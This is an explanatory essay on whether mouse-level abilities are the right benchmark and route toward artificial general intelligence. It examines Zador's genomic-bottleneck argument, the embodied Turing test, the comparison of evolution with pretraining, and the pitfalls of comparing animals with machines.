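# Mouse Intelligence as a Yardstick for Artificial General Intelligence

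## What is compared when a mouse is set against a machine

Some neuroscientists and AI researchers judge machines by comparing them with mice. They hold that no machine can yet do what a mouse does, and that matching a small mammal is the right next step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and perform the wide range of tasks a human can. This seems odd in 2026, when AI systems can write software and prove theorems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a June comment, which Willison (2026) copied to his weblog, that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". A house mouse can't write software or prove theorems, but it can get into a pantry at night, find the oats, eat some and leave before anyone turns on the light.

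Dwarkesh Patel drew the same contrast in *Richard Sutton* (2025), his interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel observed that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while almost no animal can do mathematics. Yet he said those systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, which every mammal has. Sutton identified this as Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Formal reasoning, which people find hard, has been fairly easy to achieve in machines, while the things animals do without effort have not.

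### Three separate claims

People who favour the mouse as a yardstick usually make three claims at once. The capability claim is that mice can do things current machine learning systems cannot. The distance claim is that the gap between a mouse and a human is smaller than the gap between current AI and a mouse. The route claim is that AI research should aim at animal-level ability first, because that is the best way to general AI. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes all three within a few lines of each other in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Any one of them can be true while the other two are false, so a reader can accept the first without accepting the rest.

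If no robot can gather shredded paper and build a nest from it, the capability claim is true. Still, nest building might be one of a few missing skills that would take a few years to engineer, while far more separates a mouse from a person, including language, mathematics and law. A laboratory might also reach general AI through office work and science, and leave physical skills such as nest building until last.

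The distance claim could hold even if the capability claim failed. This would happen if robots matched mice on every test anyone has devised, but by methods that have nothing in common with a mammal's brain, while the human brain was an enlarged and adjusted mouse brain. The mouse would then be close to the human in its working principles, and the machine would be far from both. The route claim might also fail in this case, if working out those principles from a mouse brain took too much effort for anyone to build from them.

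The route claim can also be true on its own. Perhaps separate machines already match the mouse at each skill, and the remaining task is to combine those skills in one system, which would still be very far from matching a person. Then the capability claim (read skill by skill) and the distance claim are both false. The mouse could still be the best first target because it is near, and engineers would learn something about combining skills from a project that finishes early.

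The claims also need different evidence. A well-made test can settle the capability claim one skill at a time. The distance claim first needs a measure of distance, and its defenders use different ones. Zador uses evolutionary time and neurobiology. Sutton uses understanding. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Understanding either is not quite the same as being able to build it. The route claim can be tested only by comparing a research strategy with its rivals over years.

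### A mouse's day, and how much of it laboratories can measure

A mouse spends its waking hours looking for food, fleeing predators, carrying and shaping nest material, turning seeds in its forepaws to shell them, learning its surroundings, and courting, fighting or avoiding other mice. Mice do some of this without having to learn it. They react defensively to a looming shape, which Zador takes to be a defence against birds of prey. He also describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different length and complexity. Pups of one species, raised by foster mothers of the other, still dig like their biological parents.

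Other abilities are partly innate and partly learned. The hippocampus, a brain region, contains place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal enters a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings with these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate. The map's content comes from experience, and new place fields form whenever the animal enters a new environment.

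Laboratories are best at measuring behavior they can reduce to choices and count. In *Fully autonomous mouse behavioral and optogenetic experiments in home-cage* (2021), mice do a task without a human present. They feel where a pole stands and report its position by licking to the left or the right. Once a mouse gets more than 80% correct over 100 trials, the rule reverses. Maze experiments can also measure the percentage of correct choices. *Experience‐Dependent Reorganization of Hippocampal CA3 Neuronal Ensembles Associates With Memory Generalization* (2026) tested mice on a familiar pair of maze arms and on new pairs that called for the same rule. On the first day, the mice chose correctly 82.1% of the time on the familiar pair, 71.9% on one new pair and 57.2% on another whose arms were closer together. A day later, they chose correctly 91.9% and 83.8% of the time on the two new pairs,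 respectively.

A camera can also measure flight by timing the mouse's dash to shelter. An observer can grade a finished nest, and researchers can label hours of video of two mice in a box, but neither method gives a percentage correct to compare with a machine's. This is probably one reason comparisons favor tasks with a right answer. As a result, they cover some parts of a mouse's daily behavior more than others.

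### The machine side

Nearly all the machines in these comparisons are artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of units by adjusting the connection strengths to reduce error. The number of adjustable values, called parameters, grows quickly as units are added. A fully connected network of N units can have N² connection strengths and one threshold for each unit, or N + N² parameters, so a network of 1,000 units can have 1,001,000.

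In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labeled "giraffe". In unsupervised learning, there are no labels, and the program finds regularities in the data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program, which researchers call an agent, isn't given the right answers. It acts, sometimes receives a reward, and changes to collect as much reward as possible, much as a rat learns to press a lever for sugar water. Much of the work on images uses convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, layer after layer. A large language model (LLM) is a network that engineers first train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This stage is called pretraining. Further training, some of it RL, usually teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools.

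Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and animals tend to compare well on it. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that needed more than 10⁷ labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask one question every second, day and night, for nearly four months.

A perturbation is a change to the input, such as fog, that leaves the task the same but makes it look different from training. A prior is what a learner brings to a task before its first trial, from evolution in an animal or from earlier training in a machine. No learner can do without one, and a number puzzle of Zador's makes it plain why. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the formula

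2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for x = 1 to 4, and for x = 5 it gives 42. The four examples fit both rules perfectly. Only a leaning toward simple rules, which the learner had before it met any of the numbers, selects 10.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim." In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines had mostly ignored this distinction, although researchers who study infants or animals are expected to observe it. Babies, for example, know something about gravity,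 since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because they lack motor control.

Adjusting a test for a subject's limitations does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees raised near people never learn to speak, but this might be entirely because of the shape of their vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone argues that this result lets us say with more confidence that chimpanzees lack the linguistic competence itself.

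Mice show how large the gap between what an animal has learned and what it does can be. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, trained 14 mice to lick a spout for water after one tone and to hold back after another. For blocks of 20 to 40 trials, the team removed the spout but kept playing the tones. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, with the spout in place, the mice licked after 96% of the rewarded tones and 81% of the unrewarded ones, as if they had learned only that sounds mean water. Without the spout, the figures were 93% and 19%. When the spout returned, the mice again licked after nearly every tone. The team measured discrimination with d′, the difference between the two lick rates after each is converted to standard deviations, where 0 means the animal does not tell the tones apart.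 It rose from 0.40 to 2.46 when the spout was removed and fell to 0.53 when it returned. Seven mice that the team followed throughout learning reached expert level after an average of 4,728 trials when scored with the spout and 1,765 when scored without it. Rats and two ferrets showed the same pattern on other tasks.

Even 1,765 trials may be too high an estimate. OneNeuro's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025) describes a later experiment from Kuchibhotla's laboratory, which recorded neurons in the auditory cortex from the first day of training and found that mice learned a similar two-tone rule in 20 to 40 trials. The mice kept making mistakes long afterwards, which the researchers interpret as tests by animals that already knew the rule. They infer this from brain activity, and unrewarded trials are also an imperfect measure of what an animal knows. The review *Slow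 or sudden* (2022) notes that rats trained to run for water run faster when the water fails to appear, so withholding a reward can change behaviour as well as reveal knowledge. If learning such a rule takes between 20 and 4,728 trials depending on how it is scored, a single figure for "how fast mice learn" means little without its method.

Test conditions can also hide what a language model is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, recount a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the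 people had seen. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in one direction only, doubting every success and taking every failure at face value.

They have a point, but it is just as easy to explain away any failure by supposing a hidden competence, and then no failure could count against a claim of capability. The remedy is to test the explanation, as the people who taught Nim to sign did. *Just aware enough*, a 2026 paper on evaluating awareness in machines, quotes a usable definition from Harding and Sharadin, that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". By that definition, the mice at trial 1,500 could tell the tones apart, whatever their scores.

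Firestone describes one machine failure that he thinks no excuse can explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on puzzles made of simple outlines. The networks learned to report whether one shape touched or enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when reporting whether two shapes were the same. On one such puzzle, where people needed six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither poor visual resolution nor an awkward choice of answers could explain the failure, and ducklings manage similar tasks. Kim and colleagues thought it showed a fundamental inability in networks whose signals run in one direction only, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback connections might not be necessary for such visual reasoning.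 Failures like this one show only what particular networks could do with the training they had at the time.

### What a fair comparison must match or report

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, sets strict conditions for comparing the intelligence of two systems. Both must be able to learn the same tasks, and their priors must be comparable. The examiner then fixes a level of skill and compares how efficiently each system reaches it. On this view, comparing best scores does not compare intelligence. A mouse and a machine will hardly ever meet Chollet's conditions. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan and Togelius (2019) examined contests between people and game-playing programs, where the rules at least are the same for both sides, and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. An experimenter can match the conditions that can be matched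 and report the remaining differences.

Differences in sensory input are easy to overlook when comparing a mouse with a machine. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a network typically receives the whole image at one resolution. Changes too small for a person to see can make a network call a cat a dog, and researchers had taken this as proof that people and networks process images in astonishingly different ways. Firestone describes work in which Elsayed and colleagues required the changes to fool networks whose input passed through a model of the human retina. The changes that still worked added doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog". A mouse sees far less sharply than a person, so a robot with a good camera receives more visual detail than a mouse in the same arena.

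A comparison needs to count all the practice that the mouse and the machine have each had. The tone experiments have already given three very different totals for much the same rule. In *Learning to learn*, Levi, Aviv and Stark (2024) found that mice could learn a new visual rule after five training trials and three test trials, far fewer than most networks would need, but these mice had already learned other rules of the same kind.

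The comparison also depends on whether each subject is motivated to do the task. Experimenters reward rodents with water or sugar, children with stickers, and adults with money. Giving all of them dollars would make the procedure identical but the comparison unfair, because money would not motivate a mouse. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal can fail the mirror test, which checks whether it notices a mark on its own body, because it does not care about the mark. Animals also get less hungry and more tired during a session, while programs do not. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) advises experimenters to account for that difference in their designs.

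Mice and machines differ even more in their bodies than in their motives. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) objects that the usual networks are disembodied and passive, with researchers supplying the right data in the right form, whereas an animal decides where to look next and so chooses its own training set. A language model's tools are the nearest thing it has to a body. Lewis and Mitchell found that LLMs got worse at letter analogies when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a Python interpreter to run code. A study has to state whether it counts the interpreter as part of the system being tested, which is much like asking whether the paws are part of the mouse.

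The task should also suit the species. Ullman and colleagues cut photographs into ever smaller patches, choosing the patches by testing people. People recognised the object down to a critical size and then abruptly failed, while networks declined gradually, which suggested two different kinds of vision. When Funke and colleagues instead chose patches by testing the network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply as people's had. A mouse that has to recognise shapes on a screen, without using smell or whiskers, is at the same disadvantage as a network tested on patches chosen for people.

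A comparison can also go wrong by overrating the animal. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers would make the same mistake with mice if they compared a robot's average over a thousand runs with an imagined mouse that never misses a jump.

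### When evolution and pretraining count as practice

Priors are the hardest of these conditions to handle, as an invented contest shows. A mouse and a robot must each learn which of two doors hides food. The mouse needs 40 trials and the robot needs 20. Before the contest, the mouse had made some 100,000 choices in its life, and the robot's software had practised on 10 million choices in simulation. But placental mammals go back about 100 million years, which at two generations a year gives the mouse a line of 200 million ancestors. If each of them also made 100,000 choices, the total is 20 trillion.

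| What counts as practice | Mouse | Robot | Fewer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest only | 40 | 20 | Robot |
| The contest and everything earlier in the learner's own history | 100,040 | 10,000,020 | Mouse |
| The same, with the mouse's ancestors included | about 20 trillion | 10,000,020 | Robot |

The bottom row treats evolution as if it were pretraining, which it at least resembles. In a 2025 blog post that MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a way to avoid starting from scratch when nobody is going to run evolution again. But 20 trillion surely overstates how much experience the mouse inherited. Its ancestors passed on only their genomes, and only if they lived to breed, so what each one learned at the door was lost. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a forum post, describes natural selection as an outer algorithm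 that edits the brain, and the brain as an inner algorithm that deals with the world. Trials at the door belong to the inner algorithm, so they may not belong in the same column as generations.

The robot's entry may understate what the robot started with if its software includes a language model. That model learned from text written by people, whose ancestors were also the mouse's for most of mammalian history. Sutton would object, since he told Patel that imitating text cannot supply a prior at all. He argued that a prior is a first guess at some truth, and a model that only predicts what people would write has no truth to check its guess against. Patel thought that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which experience can then correct. This disagreement matters less than it seems for scoring a contest, because whatever the robot brought with it did shorten its learning. Researchers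 have no agreed way to convert generations into training steps, so a study does better to report the two counts separately than to add them up.

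## The argument for building mouse-level AI first

Anthony Zador's case for the mouse starts from how much animals can do at a young age. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and a spider can hunt from the start. Zador compares this with the training of a neural network. A day-old animal has lived for fewer than 100,000 seconds, which is too short a time to study millions of labelled pictures. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, had suggested that animals rely mainly on a powerful form of unsupervised learning, but Zador doubts that even this would be fast enough for the colt. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because the brain starts out with much of its wiring in place and learning adds to it.

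Natural selection should favour this arrangement. Zador imagines two species that end up equally good at surviving. Newborns of species X perform at 98% of the adult level, while those of species Y perform at 50% and need a month of practice to catch up. More of X's young survive the month, and X breeds sooner, so X outcompetes Y. Y can compete only if learning eventually makes it better at surviving than X. A fruit-eating animal, for instance, might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it still has to learn where the local groves are.

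The house mouse does not fit this premise well, since its pups are born blind, hairless and unable to walk. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which Zador co-wrote, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) simulated the competition between innate skill and learning, and acknowledged that their model did not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Still, an innate ability can appear after birth, as teeth do. Rat pups, for example, are about two and a half weeks old when they map their surroundings on their first trip out of the nest.

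### The genomic bottleneck

If the wiring is innate, the genome must contain the instructions for it, and Zador's second premise is that a mammal's genome is far too small to list every connection. He does the calculation for humans. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and each is one of four DNA letters, which takes 2 bits to specify. The genome can therefore hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Recording where one connection ends means identifying one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The whole list therefore needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of the genome were used for wiring the brain.

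The table includes the mouse, which Zador leaves out, using the figure of 70 million neurons from *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). The mouse estimate assumes 1,000 connections per neuron, as in the human estimate, and a genome as long as ours, which Zador notes is about average for a mammal. The worm's figures come from Shuvaev and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Bits needed to list the wiring | Bits in the genome | Does the list fit? |
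|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 9 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ | Yes, over 2,000 times over |
| Mouse | 7 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁹ | No, about 300 times too long |
| Human | 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | No, about 600,000 times too long |

The worm's genome is large enough to specify every connection, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a simple grid of any size. The neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, may consist of many copies of one small circuit, in which case the genome would need to describe that circuit only once. Zador points out that the areas for sight and hearing have quite similar wiring.

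Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and he thinks it helps. A genome with no room for the details of a parent's brain can pass on only general rules, which are more likely than those details to work when the offspring's surroundings differ from the parent's. He takes the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times as long as ours, as a hint that evolution could have avoided the limit. But much of a very long genome is repetition, so the lungfish may not have much more room for instructions than we do.

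Zador therefore advises engineers to look for good wiring rules and starting structures, and to expect less from cleverer ways of teaching a blank network. He cites convolutional networks as an example of a structure that has already worked. Their designers built in repeated filters from the start, an idea that came partly from studies of the visual system.

### From mouse to human

The arguments so far give no reason to choose the mouse over the colt as a target. For that, Zador relies on the claim that once AI reaches mouse level, human intelligence "may be only a small step away", because there is no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Humans have some unique genes and perhaps some unique cell types, but so does every species.

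The table supports his argument more strongly than he claims. By its figures, a human brain has about 1,400 times as many connections as a mouse brain, but the two genomes are roughly the same length. Most of the extra wiring must therefore come from applying the same sort of rules to more cells. This is a stronger reason to believe that mouse and human brains share a plan than the lack of evidence for new principles. However, a small change in a rule can have a large effect, and we cannot tell from these figures which rules changed.

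Zador also argues from the evolutionary timeline. Our vertebrate ancestors appeared about 500 million years ago, with perhaps the intellect of a shark. The neocortex already had its basic organisation in the first placental mammals, about 100 million years ago, while *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old. He infers from our species' late arrival that language and reason may be fairly easy to achieve in a brain with a solid foundation.

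The relevant interval for comparing mice and people is the time since their lines split. Both descend from those early placental mammals, so by Zador's dates they have had up to 100 million years to grow apart, or nearly five hours of the day. The last minute separates us only from earlier humans, who were already very different from mice. A fifth of vertebrate history is hardly the "blink" that he describes.

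The idea behind the calendar comes from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which Zador quotes at length. Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a trick perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that these feel easy, and only reasoning feels like work. This is the reasoning behind Moravec's paradox. Because people are still beginners at abstract thought, a machine does not have to be very good at it to beat them, and a program could defeat the world's chess champion long before a robot could fetch the chess set and lay out the pieces.

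Some people take the distance claim further. They argue that if mouse and human brains share a plan and differ mainly in size, a working artificial mouse would be like a small language model with a sound design, and engineers could scale it up to human level and beyond. On this view, a mouse is already a general intelligence, though not a very clever one, because it can handle whatever its senses deliver in real time. They also argue that larger versions of the artificial mouse could eventually become more capable than language models, because they would learn by predicting the physical world rather than what people write.

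### The embodied Turing test

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into a test and a research programme in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. NeuroAI is research that looks to brains for ideas about AI. Zador's 26 co-authors included LeCun and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The journal version is Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023).

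In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the embodied Turing test, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. In 2023, the 27 researchers judged that no AI system was close to passing.

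They name three things that almost all kinds of animals do well. Animals move around and handle objects with a purpose. Animals also cope with new situations, while a program that beats people at the video game *Breakout* can fail completely if a few pixels change. And animals use little energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years.

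The tests get harder in roughly the order in which evolution added abilities. They start with moving toward food and away from threats, which almost all animals do. Later tests cover combining the senses, telling food from danger, finding the way back to a place, weighing a possible reward against a possible threat, and acting on objects with precision. Even worms can do most of these to some extent. The programme therefore works through the animals that laboratories know best, from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Engineers would apply what worked for one species to the next. Zador and his co-authors think that adapting a faithful model of one animal to another species, even to humans, "may be straightforward".

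The AI would be judged against recordings of real animals. Three-dimensional video now captures a large part of a species' ethogram, the catalogue of its behaviours, and physics simulators can run a virtual body with muscles, tendons and paws. Different groups could focus on motor control, continual learning, memory over a lifetime or social behaviour, as long as they used the same tasks.

The paper is also a request for resources. The group wants to train researchers in both neuroscience and engineering, build a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator or a large telescope, and fund basic research on how the brain works as a whole. American grants mostly support separate groups with separate questions, so it wants the government to direct the effort, perhaps through a new agency. Many of the 27 work in the field that would receive the money. That doesn't make them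 wrong, but it is a reason to examine each step of their argument carefully.

The embodied Turing test is too strict to settle the capability claim. An artificial beaver that built a stronger dam in half the time would fail, because any observer could tell it from a real one. The proposal also doesn't specify who judges the animal, for how long or how closely. Zador, Escola and colleagues describe Turing's original test as a simple qualitative standard and want theirs to work in the same spirit, but they also want standardised challenges to measure progress. A virtual mouse could score well on every challenge and still look wrong to anyone who has kept mice.

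Work toward the test has included several simulated rodents. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who include two of the 27, trained virtual animals to copy recorded movements. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) used a statistical measure, rather than a judge, to compare a virtual rat's movements with those of real rats. A stricter proposal, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), also requires a model's internal activity to be indistinguishable from brain recordings. It allows models without bodies. Models did well enough on one well-known primate vision dataset that the proposal recommends moving on to other data.

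### Networks that grow from a small genome

The genomic bottleneck is easier to test than a whole artificial animal, because a researcher can apply it to an ordinary neural network. Shuvaev and colleagues did this with two networks. The larger, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. The smaller, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's connections. Each unit of the p-network has a label made of binary digits, which stand for molecular tags on a neuron. For every pair of units, the g-network takes the two labels as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

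The team started with a random p-network and trained it briefly on its task. They trained the g-network to reproduce the connection strengths that resulted, built a new p-network from this imperfect copy, and trained that one briefly in turn. For the simplest task, they went round this loop 500 times. The goal was to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here G is the genome, E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the genome's size, and γ sets the weight given to size. In practice, the team chose a size and then reduced the error.

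They first tried handwritten digits. A p-network of about 600,000 parameters gets 10% of them right with random connections, which is chance, and 98% after full training. When built from a g-network 322 times smaller, it got 94% right with no further training, and with a g-network 1,038 times smaller, it got 79%. On small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a p-network built from a g-network 92 times smaller got 76% right before further training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. So a small genome can pass on a skill that would take far more numbers to write out in full.

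However, the compressed networks didn't learn any faster, which surprised the team. On the photographs, they began at a higher score and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training. Zador argued in 2019 that innate wiring enables animals "to learn very rapidly", but in this experiment it only gave the network a head start. Evolution may well have shaped the speed of learning too, but the team would have to model that separately, which they suggest as a next step.

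The networks had mixed results on new tasks. A network whose genome came from digits learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. The bottleneck helped more with a simulated cheetah that had to run forward. Ordinary networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned just as much reward. With a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network, the cheetah ran normally from the first attempt. When the team raised gravity by 50%, these compressed networks adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn the tumbling. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck keeps general solutions and discards odd ones.

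*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) describes a version closer to biology. Its matrix X lists which genes each neuron expresses, and a second matrix, O, gives how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The wiring is then W = XOXᵀ. Training changes X and O but never adjusts a connection directly. In one variant, a neuron's position determines which genes it expresses. This variant reached over 80% accuracy on the digits with about 4,000-fold compression. By my arithmetic, about 150 numbers specify more than 600,000 connections.

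These ratios are much larger than the 300-fold compression estimated above for the mouse, but they may have more to do with the digit task than with genomes. Barabási and colleagues also tried an encoding based on random numbers, with no biology in it, and it did about as well for the multilayer network. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss. Reading digits is an easy skill to compress, and nobody knows how far a mouse's skills could be compressed.

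### Mathematics before mice

Evolution produced animals that could move and see long before it produced any that could do algebra. AI has developed in the opposite order. In 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. By 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues described AI systems that pass medical licensing exams, write software and produce publishable prose, and called frontier language models impressively robust within the domain of language.

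They present this as Moravec's pattern "in a new form", and in one respect it is. Moravec said that abstract thought is not very difficult in itself, and machines that master it early are evidence for this. But in the same passage he said that reasoning is "effective only because" much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. A system that reasons well without a body is evidence against this second statement. The argument for building mouse-level AI first also depends on that statement, because if reasoning doesn't need an animal's foundation, engineers can build reasoning and animal-level abilities in either order.

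Defenders of the argument can reply that language models get this foundation secondhand, from text written by people who had bodies and knew the physical world. Zador, Fellous and colleagues think this secondhand knowledge is thin. A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word "heavy", while a language model has only been trained on the word alongside other words. They point to robots that fail when an object differs modestly from the training examples. This is a fair account of why machines that use language so well still handle objects clumsily. Accepting it also means accepting that engineers could get a long way into language and reasoning with secondhand knowledge, without first building mouse-level AI.

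The time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. No vertebrate has evolved wheels in 500 million years, but people were making them before they had iron. Natural selection keeps whatever helps an animal breed now, so an ability such as mathematics may have appeared late because it was hard to evolve, or because it would have been little help to earlier animals such as sharks.

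A common objection to copying brains is that engineers didn't build aeroplanes by copying birds. Zador answers that a plane outdoes a bird in speed, range and cargo, but can't dive into the water for a fish. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a similar structure to the brain will match it. The 2023 paper adds that engineers who wanted an aircraft to fly through dense foliage and land on a branch would benefit from studying birds closely. This reply works for folding laundry in a cluttered bedroom, where the machine has to cope with a world arranged for human hands, but less well for proving a theorem, where only the proof matters.

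The past decade of AI fits poorly with the claim that brains are the best guide. Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers, the network design behind today's language models, are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", since they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. The 2026 paper, on which he is first author, says however that the attention mechanism in transformers draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited resources to what is relevant. The two statements are compatible if the influence is very loose, and the 2023 paper uses the phrase "loosely inspired". Such a loose influence does little to support the case that engineers should study mouse circuits in detail.

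### Pretraining in the role of the genome

Zador's complaint that networks start as blank slates fitted the image classifiers of 2019, but it fits a language model only before pretraining. By the time a user gives the model a new task, it has already learned an enormous amount, and a few worked examples in the prompt may be enough for it to do the task. Karpathy makes the same point when he calls pretraining a "crappy evolution". Zador partly anticipated this when he suggested that one could just as accurately call supervised learning "supervised evolution".

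He did see a difference between genetic inheritance and transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a trained network for a new task. Transfer learning usually passes on all or most of the network's connection strengths, while a parent animal passes on only what fits in the genome. If this bottleneck is what makes inherited knowledge general, ordinary pretraining should transfer less well than pretraining that is compressed in a similar way.

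Shuvaev and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a network on the colour photographs, then on reading house numbers. A blank network needed about 20 passes through the new data. A network that inherited all the old connection strengths needed one, and so did a network that inherited them through a g-network 92 times smaller. The compressed genome had kept everything useful, but in this main comparison it offered no advantage over plain pretraining. It did help when the team passed on only the first layer, where the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one after 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers through the g-network was worse than starting with a blank network. The network had only about 1.4 million weights, so the result may not extend to language models with billions. It does suggest that pretraining can do the genome's job and that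 the bottleneck improves on it in some cases.

In the lecture slides *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador goes further and says that animal learning is no better than machine learning. He notes that experimenters have to adapt a task to an animal's instincts before they can train it, and he argues that animals do well because they start with good priors. If he is right, a machine with an equally good prior could learn as quickly as a mouse without any new discovery about how brains learn. The practical question is then where to get such a prior for controlling a body. Pretraining on text and video might provide one, though Zador, Fellous and colleagues doubt it because a network trained on such data gets no feedback on the effects of its own actions.

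They also object that a mouse keeps learning all its life, whereas a deployed model is generally frozen when training ends. The comparison with a genome does not answer this objection, because pretraining may stand in for the wiring a mouse inherits but not for what it learns afterward. Engineers let models look up documents, give them longer inputs, or retrain them on new material. The 2026 paper calls these workarounds, since the first two leave the model's own knowledge unchanged and retraining tends to damage what the model had already learned.

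In their roadmap for the alternative, the proponents place methods that replace random starting weights with structured ones five to ten years away, and systems that organise themselves from genome-like programs ten to twenty years away.

### Whether a larger mouse would be enough

A shared brain plan is not enough to support the scaling argument. An elephant's brain follows the mammalian plan and weighs about three times as much as a human's, yet elephants do not write. Apes are more like us, but Nim Chimpsky never learned grammar, and according to Zador's slides, Koko the gorilla had 1,000 signs but no syntax. Alongside Koko's example, Zador notes that humans have specialised language areas in the brain. If those areas matter, anyone scaling up an artificial mouse would have to add them or discover how they form.

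Zador wrote in 2019 that much of human intelligence seems to come from an "elaboration" of the neocortex, which could include changes in wiring as well as growth. He has not claimed that size alone is enough. In the slides, he attributes human success mostly to culture. He says that people achieved little for more than 100,000 years and nearly died out 70,000 years ago, and that their fortunes changed because they could pass on knowledge by speech and later by writing. Culture "breaks the genomic bottleneck" because books can hold knowledge that does not fit in the genome.

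This supports the distance claim but weakens the route claim. If culture made most of the difference between apes and humans, the brain itself needed only a small change, as Zador says. But language models learn from written culture, so AI companies have begun with the part of human intelligence he considers decisive, without first building mouse-level AI.

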